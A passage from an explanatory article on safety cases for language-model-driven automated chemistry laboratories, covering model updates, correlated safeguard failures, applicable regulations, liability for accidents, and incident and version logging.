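Three hundred neutralisations at 0.5 mol/L provide little evidence about the safety of the same procedure at 5 mol/L, where the reaction releases ten times as much heat. Equipment that looks equivalent can also behave differently. For example, two robots dosed different amounts of water for the same quench. Zhang and colleagues want high-level commands to work unchanged on a replacement device, but they still require tests of its calibration, delays and physical limits.

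Model updates are harder to handle because they are frequent and the laboratory may not control when they happen. A newer model may make fewer mistakes overall but make some that the old one didn't. An update alone would not trigger *Safe-SDL*'s demotion rule, so a new model could run with the permission granted to the old one. At ten runs a day, 3,000 runs would take 300 days, so a laboratory may never collect that many with one version.

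That is a good reason to base as much of the safety case as possible on safeguards outside the model. Replaying old experiments can recover some of the lost evidence. Zhang and colleagues propose replaying them through the checks alone, in simulation, and on the real equipment. Replays on the equipment may use only operations that are on an allow-list, and a person has to approve those operations.

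### Safeguards that fail together

A safety case usually relies on several safeguards. As with model critics, a laboratory can multiply the safeguards' miss rates only if the safeguards fail independently. Three independent checks that each miss 1 dangerous case in 10 would together miss only 1 in 1,000.

Suppose all three checks use the same inventory record, and the record is wrong in 2 percent of dangerous cases. None of the checks can detect the danger when the record is wrong, so about 21 in 1,000 dangerous cases get through. Adding a fourth check that uses the record would barely help. A separate test of the vessel's contents, even one that misses 1 case in 10, would reduce the total to about 2 in 1,000.

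*Safe-SDL* claims that no single failure can cause physical harm without getting past several independent layers of protection. This is doubtful, because in the sequence it describes, the simulation and the test against the operating limits both depend on the same initial sensor readings. The layers can count as independent only if the laboratory has looked for shared sensors, records, power supplies and assumptions, and has tested what happens when each one fails.

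### Rules that apply now

None of the main safety rules specifically addresses procedures written by language models. Most apply to the work or the equipment, regardless of who or what wrote the instructions.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US laboratory standard, enforced by OSHA | In force | Employers' plans for protecting laboratory workers from hazardous chemicals |
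| UK Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations | In force | Risk assessment and control of exposure |
| IEC 61508 | Published standard | Functional safety, meaning electronic systems that have to act correctly to prevent harm |
| ISO 10218 | Published standard | Industrial robots and the workspaces around them |
| IEC 61010 | Published standard | Electrical safety of laboratory equipment, including automated equipment |
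| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Design and construction of machines, including safety software |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | AI in certain listed uses or with a safety function in certain products |

The US standard requires a written chemical hygiene plan that identifies which operations need the employer's prior approval. A laboratory could include model-written procedures among them. The standard protects employees, so it may not cover unpaid students. In Britain, employers must assess the risk before starting work that could expose staff to hazardous substances, and review the assessment when the work changes significantly. If an agent changes reagents between runs, the employer might have to review the assessment each time, unless the original covered every combination the agent may choose.

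IEC 61508, a technical standard that is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, is useful for a safety case because it grades safety functions by how often they may fail. At its lowest grade, an interlock that rarely has to act may fail between 1 time in 100 and 1 time in 10 when needed. Designers must also consider failures that share a cause. The standard can support a claim about the stirrer interlock, but not about the language model's choice of concentration.

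The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It has no transition period, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. The regulation requires makers to address fires, explosions and toxic emissions from substances the machine uses. If a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people, the machine must give a warning by sound or light.

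However, the regulation excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A rig built for one project may be excluded, but a liquid handler on general sale probably isn't. A permanent robotic laboratory that a university built for itself is harder to classify. If the exclusion doesn't apply, the university counts as the manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who builds machinery and puts it into service for their own use.

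The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists machine-learning safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" among the categories that require an outside assessment. A camera system that keeps learning to recognise capped vials, and blocks the pump when it detects one, could fall into that category. A model that only drafts the procedure probably wouldn't, because preventing harm isn't its function.

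A package of amendments to the AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. High-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed stand-alone uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Running a chemistry laboratory isn't one of the listed uses. For machines, the amendments move the detailed requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028 (text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026).

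The amendments also narrow the meaning of "safety component". Orrick reports that AI used only for convenience or better performance no longer counts, but AI whose failure would endanger people still does. A language model that sends commands to a reactor could fit either description, because it is used to save work but a wrong command could injure someone.

The AI Act's exemption for systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research adds to the uncertainty. According to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, other AI systems remain covered when researchers use them, so a general-purpose chatbot isn't exempt just because a laboratory uses it. A separate exemption covers testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A Commission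 text reposted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* acknowledges requests for clearer guidance on both exemptions.

### Who answers for an accident

Suppose a model writes 5 mol/L instead of 0.5, the checks let it through, and the caustic product burns a technician. Four organisations might share responsibility:

- **The laboratory** employed the technician, approved the system and set its limits. Workplace safety law in the United States and Britain places the main duties on employers, and using a robot doesn't remove them.
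- **The integrator** connected the model to the equipment. It may be responsible if its contract required a concentration check and the check didn't work.
- **The equipment maker** has a strong defence if the pump delivered exactly what the file specified. It has a weaker one if a safety cut-out failed.
- **The model developer** supplied the system that wrote the wrong number, but may argue that its terms required the customer to check the output.

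*Safe-SDL* assigns responsibility by layer. Scientists are responsible for the research plan, safety engineers and compliance officers for the operating limits, and integrators and equipment vendors for the hardware. This is useful inside a laboratory because each limit has an owner, but it leaves out the model developer and can't determine who pays after an accident.

The developer's legal position is the least settled. A revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence but generally has to show that a defect caused the harm. Courts would have to decide whether one wrong concentration in a procedure makes a general-purpose model defective, particularly if its developer never offered it for controlling reactors. The directive doesn't cover damage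 to property used only for work, so a laboratory couldn't use it to recover the cost of a broken instrument. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

Experiments that cross borders are harder still, because a customer in one country may use a model from a second to run equipment in a third. *Safe-SDL* notes that no international framework yet allocates liability in such networks, and calls for creating one before a major accident makes it unavoidable.

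### Sharing incidents and recording versions

Accident records for automated laboratories are too sparse to estimate the accident rates that a safety case needs. *Safe-SDL* proposes that laboratories pool anonymised reports of incidents and near misses, possibly through an international system like those in aviation and nuclear power. Companies could report a failure without revealing the purpose of the experiment. The paper also suggests reporting incidents per hour of operation, sorted by severity, so that laboratories could compare their records.

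Automatic demotion could discourage teams from reporting near misses, since a report could mean losing their overnight runs. *Safe-SDL* recommends a reporting culture that avoids blame, but doesn't discuss how this conflicts with its own promotion rule.

A shared report is much more useful if it identifies exactly what was running. Zhang and colleagues propose a manifest for every run, with the versions of the code and data format, the equipment, its calibration and a hash of the model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file changes. Each logged event would also record the following:

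| Information | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| The readings available at the time, with any missing or outdated values marked | Whether the system acted on a bad reading |
| The exact command and its settings | Whether the equipment received what the checks approved |
| The decision of the safety check, with its reason and any override by a person | Whether a safeguard failed or someone bypassed it |
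| The device's response | Whether the pump failed or the model gave it a wrong command |
| The time on each device's clock, and the difference between the clocks | Whether the stirrer stopped before or after the pump started |

For a language model, the manifest would also need the full prompt and the approved protocol file, because a small change to either can change what the robot does. Recording the model itself may be difficult if it runs on a company's servers, because the laboratory cannot calculate a hash for it as it could for a downloaded model. The laboratory then has to rely on the company's version name, and on the company changing that name whenever it changes the model.

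*Safe-SDL* would also sign its logs cryptographically, so that nobody could alter them unnoticed after an accident. Reliable version records are useful even if no accident happens. Without them, a laboratory with 3,000 clean runs can't tell how many used the current model, prompt and protocol, so it can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate of the system it wants to leave unattended.
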